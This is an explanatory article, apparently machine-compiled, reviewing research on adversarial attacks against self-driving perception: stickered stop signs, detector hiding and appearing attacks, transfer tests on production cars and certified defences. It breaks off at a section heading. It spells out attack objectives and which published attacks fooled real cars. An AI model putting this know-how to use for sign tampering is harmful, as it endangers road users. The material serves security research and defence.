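# Attacks on autonomous-driving perception: altered stop signs, laser beams at night and camera-lidar fusion

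## How a self-driving car perceives the road, and how that can be attacked

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a list of the objects, signs and lanes around the vehicle. In self-driving cars and many driver-assistance systems, neural networks trained on large collections of labelled images and scans do most of this work. Since the late 2010s, security researchers have found ways to make these networks misread a road scene or miss part of it, using stickers on stop signs, laser light, oddly shaped objects on the road and false echoes sent to a sensor. How much such a mistake affects safety depends on whether it changes the vehicle's braking or steering, and many mistakes do not.

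A car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour, or about 13 metres per second, while its camera takes 30 pictures a second. In each picture, a detector, which is a network that finds and names the objects in a whole scene, returns a rectangle around the sign with a label and a confidence score. (A classifier only names what an already cropped image shows.) If the car also has lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, a second detector works on the point cloud, the set of 3D points that a scan produces. This detector can find the shape and distance of the plate and post, but not the word on the plate.

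Detectors make occasional mistakes, so a tracking step links the rectangles from frame to frame and passes on only the objects that persist. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a common design in which the tracker opens a track for an object after H frames of steady detection and deletes it only after R frames without any. For a camera running at 30 frames a second, the settings cited in the paper work out to H = 6 and R = 60. The tracker therefore starts tracking the sign a fifth of a second after the detector begins finding it reliably, and drops it only after two seconds of misses.

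The planner uses the tracked objects to work out a path and a speed, and in this case schedules a stop at the line. Control software converts the plan into brake and steering commands. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, that each stage relies on the output of the one before. A perception error can therefore end in a wrong manoeuvre. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, use a braking distance of roughly 15 metres at 30 mph, so the tracker must be tracking the sign by the time the car is that far from the line.

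### What the sensors measure, and how a car combines them

A camera records colour, texture and lettering in fine detail, so traffic sign recognition depends on it. It does not measure distance directly, so a neural network has to estimate distance from the image. Darkness, low sun, a wet road or mud on the lens can ruin the image. Viktor (2026) notes in *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a review of 65 studies, that a network may keep returning confident detections from a ruined image because its confidence score does not measure whether the sensor is working.

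Lidar measures distance to within centimetres, according to the review *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, and it works at night. But its points become sparser with distance, and small or dark objects may return very few of them. Glass and water give missing or strange returns, while fog, rain and snow weaken the pulses and add stray points. Radar measures distance with radio waves and uses the shift in their frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. It works in darkness and most bad weather. However, its angular resolution is usually coarse, so two neighbouring objects can appear as one, and signals that bounce off several surfaces can cause it to detect objects that aren't there.

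Sensor fusion combines data or results from several sensors into one description of the scene. Early fusion joins raw data or low-level features before any detector runs, for example by projecting lidar points onto the camera image. This preserves detail but needs precise calibration, and Viktor warns that one degraded input can contaminate the shared representation. Late fusion runs each sensor's detector first and then matches the results by rule. A typical rule projects the lidar's 3D box onto the image, divides the area where it overlaps the camera's box by the total area the two cover, and accepts a match if the result exceeds a threshold. Many recent research systems take a middle approach, in which each sensor has its own network to extract features and another network learns from recorded drives how to merge them. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous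 Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this mid-level fusion.

Suppose a car has broken down 40 metres ahead and low sun has washed out the camera image. The lidar detector returns a car-shaped box and the camera detector returns nothing. A late-fusion rule that keeps only objects both sensors detect will delete the stalled car. A rule that keeps objects either sensor detects will make the planner brake for it, but will also make it brake when the road ahead is clear if spray from a lorry produces a phantom object in the lidar data. Learned fusion has no such rule for an engineer to inspect, and the result depends on how much weight training has put on each sensor.

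A system that combines sensors can rely on one much more than another. Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar systems on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and disturbed one sensor at a time in software. In the two systems that detect objects, the strongest vertical motion blur cut mean average precision (a standard score for finding objects and labelling them correctly) by about a quarter, while deleting 70% of the radar points cut it by less than 3%. The two disturbances are not physically equivalent, and the radar data in nuScenes is sparse to begin with, so the size of the gap is not very informative. Its direction fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation that such networks generally propose objects from the camera image and then use radar to refine them. Good radar can do little for an object that the camera branch never proposed. Viktor notes a similar dependence in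 hardware, where a car with several kinds of sensor may still rely on one processor, one calibration chain or one power supply.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Write f for the model and x for an image that it handles correctly. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

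The double bars stand for the size of the change, and ε caps it, often at a level that people do not notice. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer t, the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. An attacker who has the model can use ordinary optimisation, computing how the output responds to each pixel and then adjusting the pixels in the direction that increases the error. Attacks on road objects often limit where the change appears instead of its size, so it can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes within a patch on the sign.

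In a digital attack the altered pixels go straight into the model. A physical attack has to put the change on a real object and leave the car's camera to photograph it, and a good deal gets lost on the way. Printers reproduce colours inexactly. As the car approaches, the sign grows from a few dozen pixels across to several hundred and its angle shifts, while the light may change and the camera adds blur and noise of its own. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists distance, angle, lighting and camera limitations among the distortions that a physical attack must survive. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation, is to design one pattern against many simulated views at once. In symbols, the attacker picks the pattern p that minimises

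E_v [ L( f( v(x, p) ) ) ],

where v is a randomly drawn viewing condition, L is a penalty that is low when the model makes the desired error, and E_v is the average over all the views. An average can of course hide a pattern that works well from afar and badly close up.

Detectors are harder to attack than classifiers. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, observe that an attacker has to defeat both the detection of an object and the label assigned to it, and has to keep doing so through most of a video as the viewpoint moves. They cite earlier tests in which physical examples designed to fool classifiers did not fool two standard detectors.

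Attacks also differ in their aims. A hiding attack keeps the system from detecting a real sign or object, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that is not there. Attackers can also try to make the system mistake one sign for another. In the stalled-car example, if the self-driving car accepts only objects that both sensors confirm, an attacker can hide an object by defeating one sensor but must deceive both to make one appear. The reverse is true if the car accepts objects that either sensor detects, so neither rule protects against both hiding and appearing attacks.

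Attackers also differ in what they know about the target model. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of it, which few outsiders could have for a commercial car. NIST still defends studying white-box attacks as a way to test against the worst case. A black-box attack requires no knowledge of the model's internals, although the attacker may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a transfer attack, which is a type of black-box attack, the attacker designs the attack on one model, the surrogate, and then uses it on another. This can work because different networks often learn similar boundaries between categories, but it isn't guaranteed to. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows a network's architecture but not its trained parameters.

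### Frames and outcomes

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack works. A trial may be a single image, a video frame or a whole drive, and the rate can differ greatly depending on which is used.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car in the opening example takes about 100 frames to get from 60 metres out to its last braking point at 15 metres. If an attack hides the sign in the 50 most distant frames, the detector then finds it in six consecutive frames, the tracker opens a track at about 35 metres, and the car stops with room to spare. The attack's success rate is 50% by frames but 0% by outcome. Hiding the sign in the nearest 50 frames also fails, because the track already exists and can survive 50 misses. But if the 50 misses are spread so that the detector never gets six hits in a row, no track opens and the car drives through,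 which makes the success rate 100% by outcome but still 50% by frames.

Erasing an existing track is harder. Jia and colleagues calculate that even a 98% success rate per frame is not enough when R = 60. If the frames were independent, the chance of 60 misses in a row would be 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30%. Their attack gets around this by targeting the tracking itself. It suppresses the object's true box and substitutes a slightly shifted one, so that the tracker computes a false velocity and the track drifts away from the real object. On recorded driving clips, altering three frames in a row was enough nearly every time, while attacks aimed at detection alone succeeded at most 25% of the time.

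Wang and colleagues used printed stop signs to compare how often attacks succeed in individual frames with whether they make a car run the sign. They filmed five pairings of a published attack with a detector on a real road, measured how often the detector missed the sign at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. The attacks succeeded in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

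Even the 71.2% success rate overstates the attack's effect, because it is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest the detector, an older one named YOLO v2, also missed the unaltered sign. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector misses an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

With gentler braking, one of the same attacks did make the car run the stop sign in up to half of the simulated drives, depending on the tracker's settings. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter for braking, the average violation rate rose from zero to around 70%. The early attacks seem to have been badly matched to the driving task, but this doesn't show that the cars were safe from them.

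### Which cars, and which attacks, researchers have studied

Most tests on real cars concern driver assistance, which a human driver must supervise. A driverless system drives without human supervision within set conditions. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, grades automation from level 0 to level 5. At levels 1 and 2, the system helps with speed, steering or both, but the driver remains fully responsible. At level 4, the system is fully responsible within limited service areas. NHTSA advises that even the highest level of automation in cars sold to consumers requires the driver's undivided attention. Waymo alone has roughly 4,000 driverless cars, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, but it operates them as taxis, so an outside laboratory cannot simply buy one for track tests.

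A successful attack on a driver-assistance car shows that the system erred while a human was supposed to be watching the road. Showing that the same attack works on a robotaxi with different sensors and software takes further evidence. The attack may not even work on another manufacturer's car, since some production systems use spatial memorisation, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position.

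The survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan gives a rough overview of the research. It covers 48 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2025, chosen from 124 candidates, so it leaves out the first sticker experiments of 2018. Of the 48, 17 deal with cameras, 17 with lidar, 7 with radar and 7 with fusion. In 41 papers the attack manipulates the sensor's input, and attacks on later processing or on the fusion step are rare. Even in the fusion papers, the attack often disturbs only one sensor, and the experiment tests how the combined system responds. Only a few papers involve coordinated attacks on several sensors. Black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while work on lidar and radar tends to assume inside knowledge of the target.

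Only 15 of the 48 papers include real-world testing, and fewer still vary the weather and lighting. Khan and colleagues attribute this to cost and access, since such tests need closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars, and manufacturers seldom disclose how their fusion works. They used recorded data to simulate their own joint infrared and lidar attack. They are more critical of how the literature treats defence. Sixteen papers recommend sensor fusion, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they describe.

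## Stickers on a stop sign

In 2017 a team from four US universities and Samsung put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier misclassified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A human driver would have taken it for a stop sign with some graffiti. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues called their method Robust Physical Perturbations in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). Earlier printed attacks had mostly fooled classifiers under fairly stable conditions, while this one was meant to work when the sign was viewed from a moving car.

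### Computing the pattern

The method starts from the digital attack on a single photograph x. The attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

λ‖δ‖ + L( f(x + δ), t ),

with f, L and ‖δ‖ as before. Here t is Speed Limit 45, and λ sets how much the size of the change counts. On a street the result would be useless. It would alter the sky and trees behind the sign as well as the sign itself, it might call for colours that no printer can produce, and it would fit only one photograph.

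A mask, M, keeps the changes off the background. It is a grid with the same dimensions as the image, with ones where the attacker may change something and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying δ by M removes every change outside the permitted area. The mask also sets the shape of the stickers. Eykholt and colleagues made them look like graffiti, reasoning that people are used to vandalised signs and ignore them.

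For the printer, the team borrowed a penalty from earlier work on spectacle frames that fool face recognition. Take each colour c in the pattern, measure its distance from every colour p on a list of printable ones, and multiply those distances together:

NPS = Σ_c Π_p |c − p|.

If the colour c is on the list of printable colours, one of the distances is zero, so the product is also zero. A colour far from every printable colour adds a large number to the sum.

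For the changing view, the method uses expectation over transformation, averaging L over many images x_i of the sign, with one difference. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs from different distances and angles and in different light, and then added artificial cropping and brightness changes, because they thought that simulation alone would miss some physical effects. A function T_i warps the pattern to match each photograph, so that if the sign appears rotated, the stickers rotate with it. The complete problem is to find the δ that minimises

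λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + E_i [ L( f( x_i + T_i(M·δ) ), t ) ].

The team noticed that the position of the mask affected how well the attack worked, and guessed that some areas of a sign were easier to attack than others. To find those areas, they first ran the optimisation with a mask covering the whole sign. The size penalty was the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), which tends to reduce the change at most pixels to exactly zero. The remaining changes were concentrated where the classifier was most sensitive. The team then placed sticker-shaped masks over those areas and computed the pattern again with the L2 norm, which is based on squared changes and doesn't favour a few isolated pixels in the way the L1 norm does.

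### The original results

The team trained both classifiers it attacked, one on the 17 most common types of sign in LISA, a US dataset, and the other on German signs, with US stop signs replacing the German ones. The first classified 91% of its test images correctly, and the second 95.7%.

In the stationary tests, the team photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. A trial counted as a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the wrong label the team had chosen and labeled an unaltered sign correctly from the same spot. With abstract black and white stickers on the sign, the first classifier labeled it Speed Limit 45 in all 15 trials. Stickers forming the words "love" and "hate" succeeded in 10 of the 15.

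The much-quoted 100% success rate comes from 15 successes in 15 tests, and some of those were close. For example, from 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the classifier gave Speed Limit 45 a confidence of 0.37 and Stop 0.31.

For the drive-by tests, the team mounted a phone on a car and filmed while driving towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame. The abstract stickers produced the wrong label in 84.8% of those frames, and a printed poster covering the entire sign did so in all of them. For the second classifier, the team chose Speed Limit 80 as the wrong label, and the stickers produced it in 12 of the 15 stationary positions (80%) and in 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

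These are white-box results, and a person cropped each image to the sign before classification, which would not happen in a car. When the team instead cropped roughly at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the first classifier gave the chosen label 70% of the time and the second 60%. They gave a wrong label of any kind 90% and 100% of the time, which is arguably more relevant to safety.

### The dispute over detectors

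In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois raised early doubts about physical attacks in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and tested them on YOLO, a detector that divides an image into a grid and predicts boxes and labels in one pass. One attack cut the detection rate from 65% to 29% at the shorter distance but only from 28% to 27% at the longer one. They concluded that a change of distance destroys most such patterns. The title overstates what these results support, because they computed each pattern from a single image, without averaging over views.

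In their next paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran Eykholt's pictures and videos of the stickered signs through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of interest and then labels them. Both detectors found the altered sign in every published picture. In the videos they found it about as often as they found a real one.

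Lu and colleagues attributed this to the cropping. Cutting tightly around the sign and resizing the result to a standard 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the variation in size and slant that could otherwise stop a pattern from working. A detector places its own box around the sign imprecisely, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage shifted and rescaled by varying amounts. Detectors also work with more pixels and can use the sign's surroundings. These differences don't prove that detectors are immune, and Lu and colleagues said explicitly that they weren't claiming this. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object.

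By December both groups had fooled detectors with altered stop signs. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, computed patterns using frames from a dozen videos, then printed them and stuck them on a real sign. Faster R-CNN detected the most heavily altered of their three signs in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for an ordinary sign nearby. It detected the least altered sign in 65% of frames, slightly more often than the ordinary sign in the same test, though the ordinary sign was smaller. When they confined the changes to a small sticker, the attack succeeded only occasionally, even when they applied it digitally. They took this as evidence that predicting a bounding box gives a detector some natural protection.

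The sticker team first responded with a demonstration in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), which gave no success rates. A blog post at the end of the month, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), reported that the detectors found the stickered sign only from about 3 or 4 feet away. The team published its full account in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018).

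They had changed the objective. A classifier returns one list of probabilities, but the version of YOLO they attacked returns five boxes for each of 361 grid cells, and it detects the sign if any one of those boxes scores high enough. The new penalty is therefore the highest stop-sign probability in any box, which the attacker lowers until it falls below the detection threshold. They also placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation, because their first patterns had stopped working as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture. Finally, they replaced the size penalty with one on differences between neighbouring pixels, which gave smoother patterns that survive better at a distance.

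The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign. Eykholt and colleagues designed the patterns using YOLO, so the Faster R-CNN rows show the results of a transfer attack.

| Detector and place | Poster over the whole sign | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
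| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The reply doesn't overturn the earlier finding that signs designed for a classifier didn't fool detectors, because the signs that did fool them were designed to do so. It does show that it was premature to look for viewing conditions that would defeat the attack, since an attacker could include more of those conditions in the optimisation. However, the stickers transferred weakly outdoors. The videos also began 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign, well inside the braking distance at 30 mph, so they provide little evidence about whether the detector would have found the sign in time to brake. Eykholt and colleagues left open how the attack would affect a complete driving system.

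*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises a more basic objection, that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down with far less effort and expertise. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that ought to have one don't, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The objection seems largely right for attacks that hide a sign, although human drivers will notice a bagged sign, while they can still read a stickered one, which may stay up longer. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on Faster R-CNN, similarly argues that people would probably notice its conspicuous patterns but still read the sign correctly. The objection is weaker against attacks that make a system mistake one sign for another or detect one that isn't there, because a system built to tolerate missing signs may still obey a false one.

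### Longer distances and other signs

Zhao and colleagues set out to make both hiding and appearing attacks work at distances that matter to a car. Their hiding attack interferes with the detector's internal features as well as its final answer. A network processes an image in layers, and each layer passes on a set of numbers describing what the previous one found. In simplified form, the attack minimises

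α·C + β·p + c/D,

where C is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, p is the probability it gives to "stop sign", and D measures how far the internal features of the altered sign differ from those of the unaltered one. The other letters are weights. Since D is in the denominator, the attacker gains by disturbing the features early, before the later layers can use them.

They also found that detectors rely on context. A poorly altered sign is still easy to detect when it is on a pole beside a road, so they used image searches to collect realistic backgrounds and made the pattern work in those settings.

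On YOLO v3, the hiding attack worked in an average of 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. The lower rate at close range matters less because by then the car has little or no room left to brake. The viewing angle is a bigger problem for the attacker. Across all distances from 5 to 25 metres, the attack hid the sign in 83% of frames at 60 degrees but only 60% from straight ahead, which is closer to the view a car has for most of its approach.

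The appearing attack used a poster with one pattern nested inside another. The whole poster covers only a few pixels when seen from far away, and its centre covers about the same number when seen from close up. Both patterns could therefore target the part of the detector that handles small objects, which has less information and is easier to fool. On a cloudy day, the poster produced a false stop sign in more than 80% of frames from straight ahead at distances up to 25 metres. In sunshine, its success rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres, apparently because of reflections.

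In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that attacked object tracking, targeted the newer YOLO v5 with a 40 km/h speed limit sign. They chose that sign because they also tried two of the attacks on a production car that recognised only speed limits. Both attacks succeeded. They added blur and changes of resolution to the usual simulated views to imitate a shaking camera and a distant sign.

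In a road test at 20 to 30 km/h in sunshine, Jia and colleagues hid the sign from the detector in 96.48% of 824 frames. A pattern meant to make the detector read 40 as 60 worked in 92.87% of the frames counted in that test, and one meant to appear as a 5 km/h sign worked in 60.48%. In separate tests, the hiding attack was less reliable at some distances at night, where reflections interfered with the printed pattern.

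Their transfer results are more informative than the headline rates. The hiding pattern designed on YOLO v5 also worked in 71% to 98% of frames on four other detectors. The pattern that made a 40 sign read as 60 worked in 59% of frames on Faster R-CNN, 46% on a detector called SSD, 2% on RetinaNet and none on CenterNet. Hiding a sign only requires the detector's confidence to drop, while causing a particular misreading requires the second network to confuse the same two signs in the same way. An attacker who doesn't know the model is therefore much more likely to succeed at hiding a sign than at choosing how it is misread. However, Jia and colleagues trained all of these detectors on the same dataset, which probably made transfer easier than it would be between two manufacturers' detectors.

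### DiffSign and edge patches

Posters like Zhao's look like coloured noise and tend to work best on the model that produced them. Ma, Wang and colleagues use an image generator instead in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). In their appearing attack, DiffSign, a poster meant to pass for street art or an advertisement makes a detector report a stop sign or a speed limit.

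The generator, Stable Diffusion, turns random noise into a picture that fits a written description. For a false stop sign, the description keeps some features of the real thing but replaces the most obvious ones, for example putting a ghost in place of the word STOP. The program pastes the picture into a road scene and runs a detector on it. It then adjusts the noise and other inputs to the generator so that the next picture scores higher as a stop sign. CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, supplies a second penalty that keeps the ghost in the picture. A cropping step keeps the optimisation focused on the main object, because without cropping it tends to scatter false signs across the background.

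Outdoors, at up to 30 metres and from various angles, DiffSign produced the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall, but the rate differed greatly between the two signs. The false 5 km/h limit worked in about 97% to 99% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% in sunshine and 74.7% under cloud, but in only 47.8% at night, with the biggest losses at longer distances. Ma and colleagues suspect poor visibility, but that doesn't explain why the false speed limit was almost unaffected.

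They argue that spatial memorisation would make up for the losses at night. Memorisation makes a real sign hard to hide, and it would also help a false one persist. In a simulated car, the false sign caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the older attacks never did. DiffSign also fooled two commercial systems.

To compare DiffSign with earlier posters, Ma and colleagues pasted each pattern into 1,000 digital scenes and ran eight detectors on them. Zhao's poster succeeded 98.6% of the time on YOLO v3, the model used to create it, and no more than 20.4% of the time on any other. DiffSign averaged 82.7% across all eight. Its success rate on DETR was 42% in this test but 99% in the outdoor transfer test, so even a strong transfer result depends a good deal on the scenes chosen.

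Edge patches are meant to make an altered sign less conspicuous. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) leave the number or arrow in the middle of the sign alone, since drivers look there, and change only a narrow ring around the border. A network generates the ring and is penalised if the ring's colour or texture differs too much from the rest of the sign. In software tests, the best success rates on four classifiers ranged from 80% to 92% of images.

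For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from at most 1.5 metres away, and cropped the photographs before classifying them. The attack worked in 78.3% of photographs on the classifier it was designed for and in 43.3% to 51.7% on three others, and it grew weaker with distance. Lu and colleagues had objected to testing on cropped signs eight years earlier, and their objection applies here too. A camera also loses fine details such as a thin border first when a sign is far away, so separate evidence would be needed to show that the attack works on a detector at 20 metres.

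### Defences, and what a guarantee can cover

Slightly blurring the image before it reaches the detector defeats patterns made for a single image but does little against patterns designed to work from many views. Lu and colleagues tried two methods, one that halved the resolution and restored it, and one that smoothed out fine detail. With the single-image patterns, the detector had missed the sign in all ten images, and after either treatment it found the sign in all ten. With the many-view patterns, applied in software, it had found the sign in 12 of 260 frames, and this rose only to 27 or 19, depending on the method. Smoothing also made almost no difference to the detection of their most heavily altered printed sign. A pattern that has to work at a distance and through a camera consists of bold shapes, and a filter that removed those would also remove the sign's lettering.

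Another approach is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data under their correct labels. Evtimov and colleagues considered it the most effective defence at the time, but it needs a great many examples, and they noted that existing defences still failed against attackers who adapted to them. *ShapeShifter* leaves open whether it would help against large, conspicuous changes. Adversarial training may also make a detector miss more unaltered signs, which could easily make it more dangerous than a detector that is vulnerable to rare attacks.

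Some defences come with a proof instead. Wang and colleagues cite two for detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, both aimed at patches that hide objects. ObjectSeeker uses masking and assumes that the attacker controls one patch of limited size at an unknown place in the image. The defender prepares blanking grids B_1 to B_k, each of which blacks out part of the image, so that every permitted patch is completely covered by at least one of them. The detector runs on every blanked copy of the image, and the system keeps any sign detected in at least one copy.

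Let x be the clean image and x′ the attacked one, and suppose that B_j covers the patch. The two images differ only inside the patch, so

B_j·x′ = B_j·x.

That copy contains no trace of the attack. If the detector can find the sign in the clean image under each of the k grids, it must find it in at least one copy of the attacked image, no matter what the attacker printed on the patch or how well he knows the system. An evaluator can check this condition for a given image by running the detector k times, without devising any attacks. The certified rate is the share of signs that pass.

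Eykholt's videos happen to contain an informal version of this test. When the car's camera came so close that part of the stickered sign left the picture, YOLO detected the sign again in many frames. This didn't happen with the poster, because any part of the sign still in view carried the pattern.

With 20 grids, the detector must run 20 extra times on every frame, at 30 frames a second. The protection can also reduce accuracy, because each extra run may report a sign that isn't there, and a rule strict enough to discard those reports may discard real signs as well. The certified rate also depends on how well the detector works when parts of the sign or its surroundings are hidden. In the July 2017 experiment by Lu and colleagues, YOLO found unaltered stop signs in 30% of full photographs but in only 11% after the researchers cropped away the surroundings. A well-chosen mask would do less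 harm than this cropping, and the detector was an old one, but the defense masks every frame, whether or not there is an attack.

Much of what attackers have built also doesn't fit the assumption of a single small patch. A poster covers the whole sign, and a block large enough to cover an edge patch would also hide the sign inside it. Two stickers at the top and bottom require either a very large block or a proof for two patches at once, which takes many more combinations of grids. This kind of masking doesn't protect against DiffSign, because a rule that accepts a sign found in any copy will also accept a false one.

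## Adversarial signs tested on production cars

Manufacturers don't publish their detectors, so anyone trying to fool a production car has to use a transfer attack and then drive the car past the sign to see whether it works. Three tests published between 2019 and 2022 each covered one commercial system and reported success. A later test of four cars found that most attacks failed.

### Single-car tests

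Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) reported the first of these tests in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They worked at Harman International, a car electronics supplier, and chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognised no other signs. They expected fewer than 5% of their patterns to transfer to the car, so they screened them before printing any. They showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television screen, photographed them from various distances and angles, and ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to design the patterns. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the original sign correctly, and the team chose from those which ones to print.

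Morgulis and colleagues drove a car past the printed signs on a test track in the Negev desert, for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, and recorded what its sign recognition reported. About 40% of the signs fooled it, and did so on almost every lap. That figure depends on the scoring. They counted a success when the car reported the false limit they had chosen or when its sign recognition unexpectedly froze for about a minute. They counted a failure when the car didn't react to the sign, even though that is the goal of a hiding attack. The 40% also covers only signs that had passed the screening, so an unscreened pattern would probably do much worse.

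In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers at the security company McAfee designed stickers using their own classifier and put them on a 35 mph sign. The Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, read the sign as 85. The researchers then removed stickers to see when the error would stop, and found that a single short strip of black tape was enough to cause it. No optimiser produced that strip, so the tape result is better evidence that the camera read digits unreliably than that attacks transfer between networks.

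On these cars, the driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the limit that the camera had read. When the tester did so, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but according to McAfee, the tester braked well before the car reached 85 mph. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera didn't misread the sign, though McAfee's testing of it was very limited. Mobileye told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign would have fooled a person too, and that autonomous vehicles would use crowdsourced maps as well as sensing.

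The third test was the one by Jia and colleagues in 2022, on a production car they didn't name.

### Four cars and three published attacks

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied how common the weakness is in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Their group at the University of California, Irvine, had run the simulated stop-sign drives in 2023. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), one of which they didn't test.

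Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks. They chose the three that had already transferred between academic models using a physical sign: the 2018 stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, and the attacks by Zhao and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. Under the original papers' test conditions, the rebuilt stickers and Jia's attack performed about as well as the published versions. Zhao's did better, hiding the sign 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the published version. Wang and colleagues designed each attack for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, using YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogate models.

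C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits, and C2 recognises both. Testing these five pairs of car and sign with three attacks and two surrogates gives 30 combinations. For each combination, the team drove the car past the sign three times on the roof of a parking structure, in afternoon sun. They started about 50 metres away and drove at 5 mph, the site's speed limit. The attack failed if the dashboard showed the correct sign when the driver needed it, either before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign.

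All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from C2. One was the 2018 stickers designed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was Zhao's attack designed on YOLO v5. When the team swapped the surrogates, both attacks failed in all three runs. For stop signs alone, 2 of 12 combinations worked.

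Wang and colleagues compare their overall success rate of 6.67% with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between academic models. The original rates are mostly based on frames and the new one on drives, so they aren't directly comparable. The original rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The 2018 stickers had the lowest of the three, at 18.9%, but fooled C2. Jia's attack had the highest, at 89.8%, and had already fooled one production car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations.

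The paper estimates that these results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, which seems too high. The figure is the combined market share of all five listed brands, including the one the team didn't test. Without that brand, it would be between about 19% and 30%, depending on which one it was. The estimate also assumes that one model can represent everything its brand sells.

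### A sign that stays in memory

To find out why so many attacks had failed, Wang and colleagues tested how long each car retained a detection. They parked the car, showed it a real sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been.

C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time. The stop sign stayed on C2's dashboard until the car had passed the empty spot, and the speed limit appeared there as the car passed it. C1 lost the sign every time, even after the shortest wait of 20 seconds.

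This is spatial memorisation. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds, but these three cars seem to store the sign's type and position, and to clear both only after passing that position. The design makes sense for normal driving because a new speed limit applies from the sign onwards, and a car that reads it from 40 metres away has to retain it until it gets there.

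Spatial memorisation makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to make a false one appear. The car stores a real sign once it has detected it clearly for one second, and the attacker can't remove it afterwards. A false sign also needs to fool the detector for only a second.

### The metrics SysHA and SysAA

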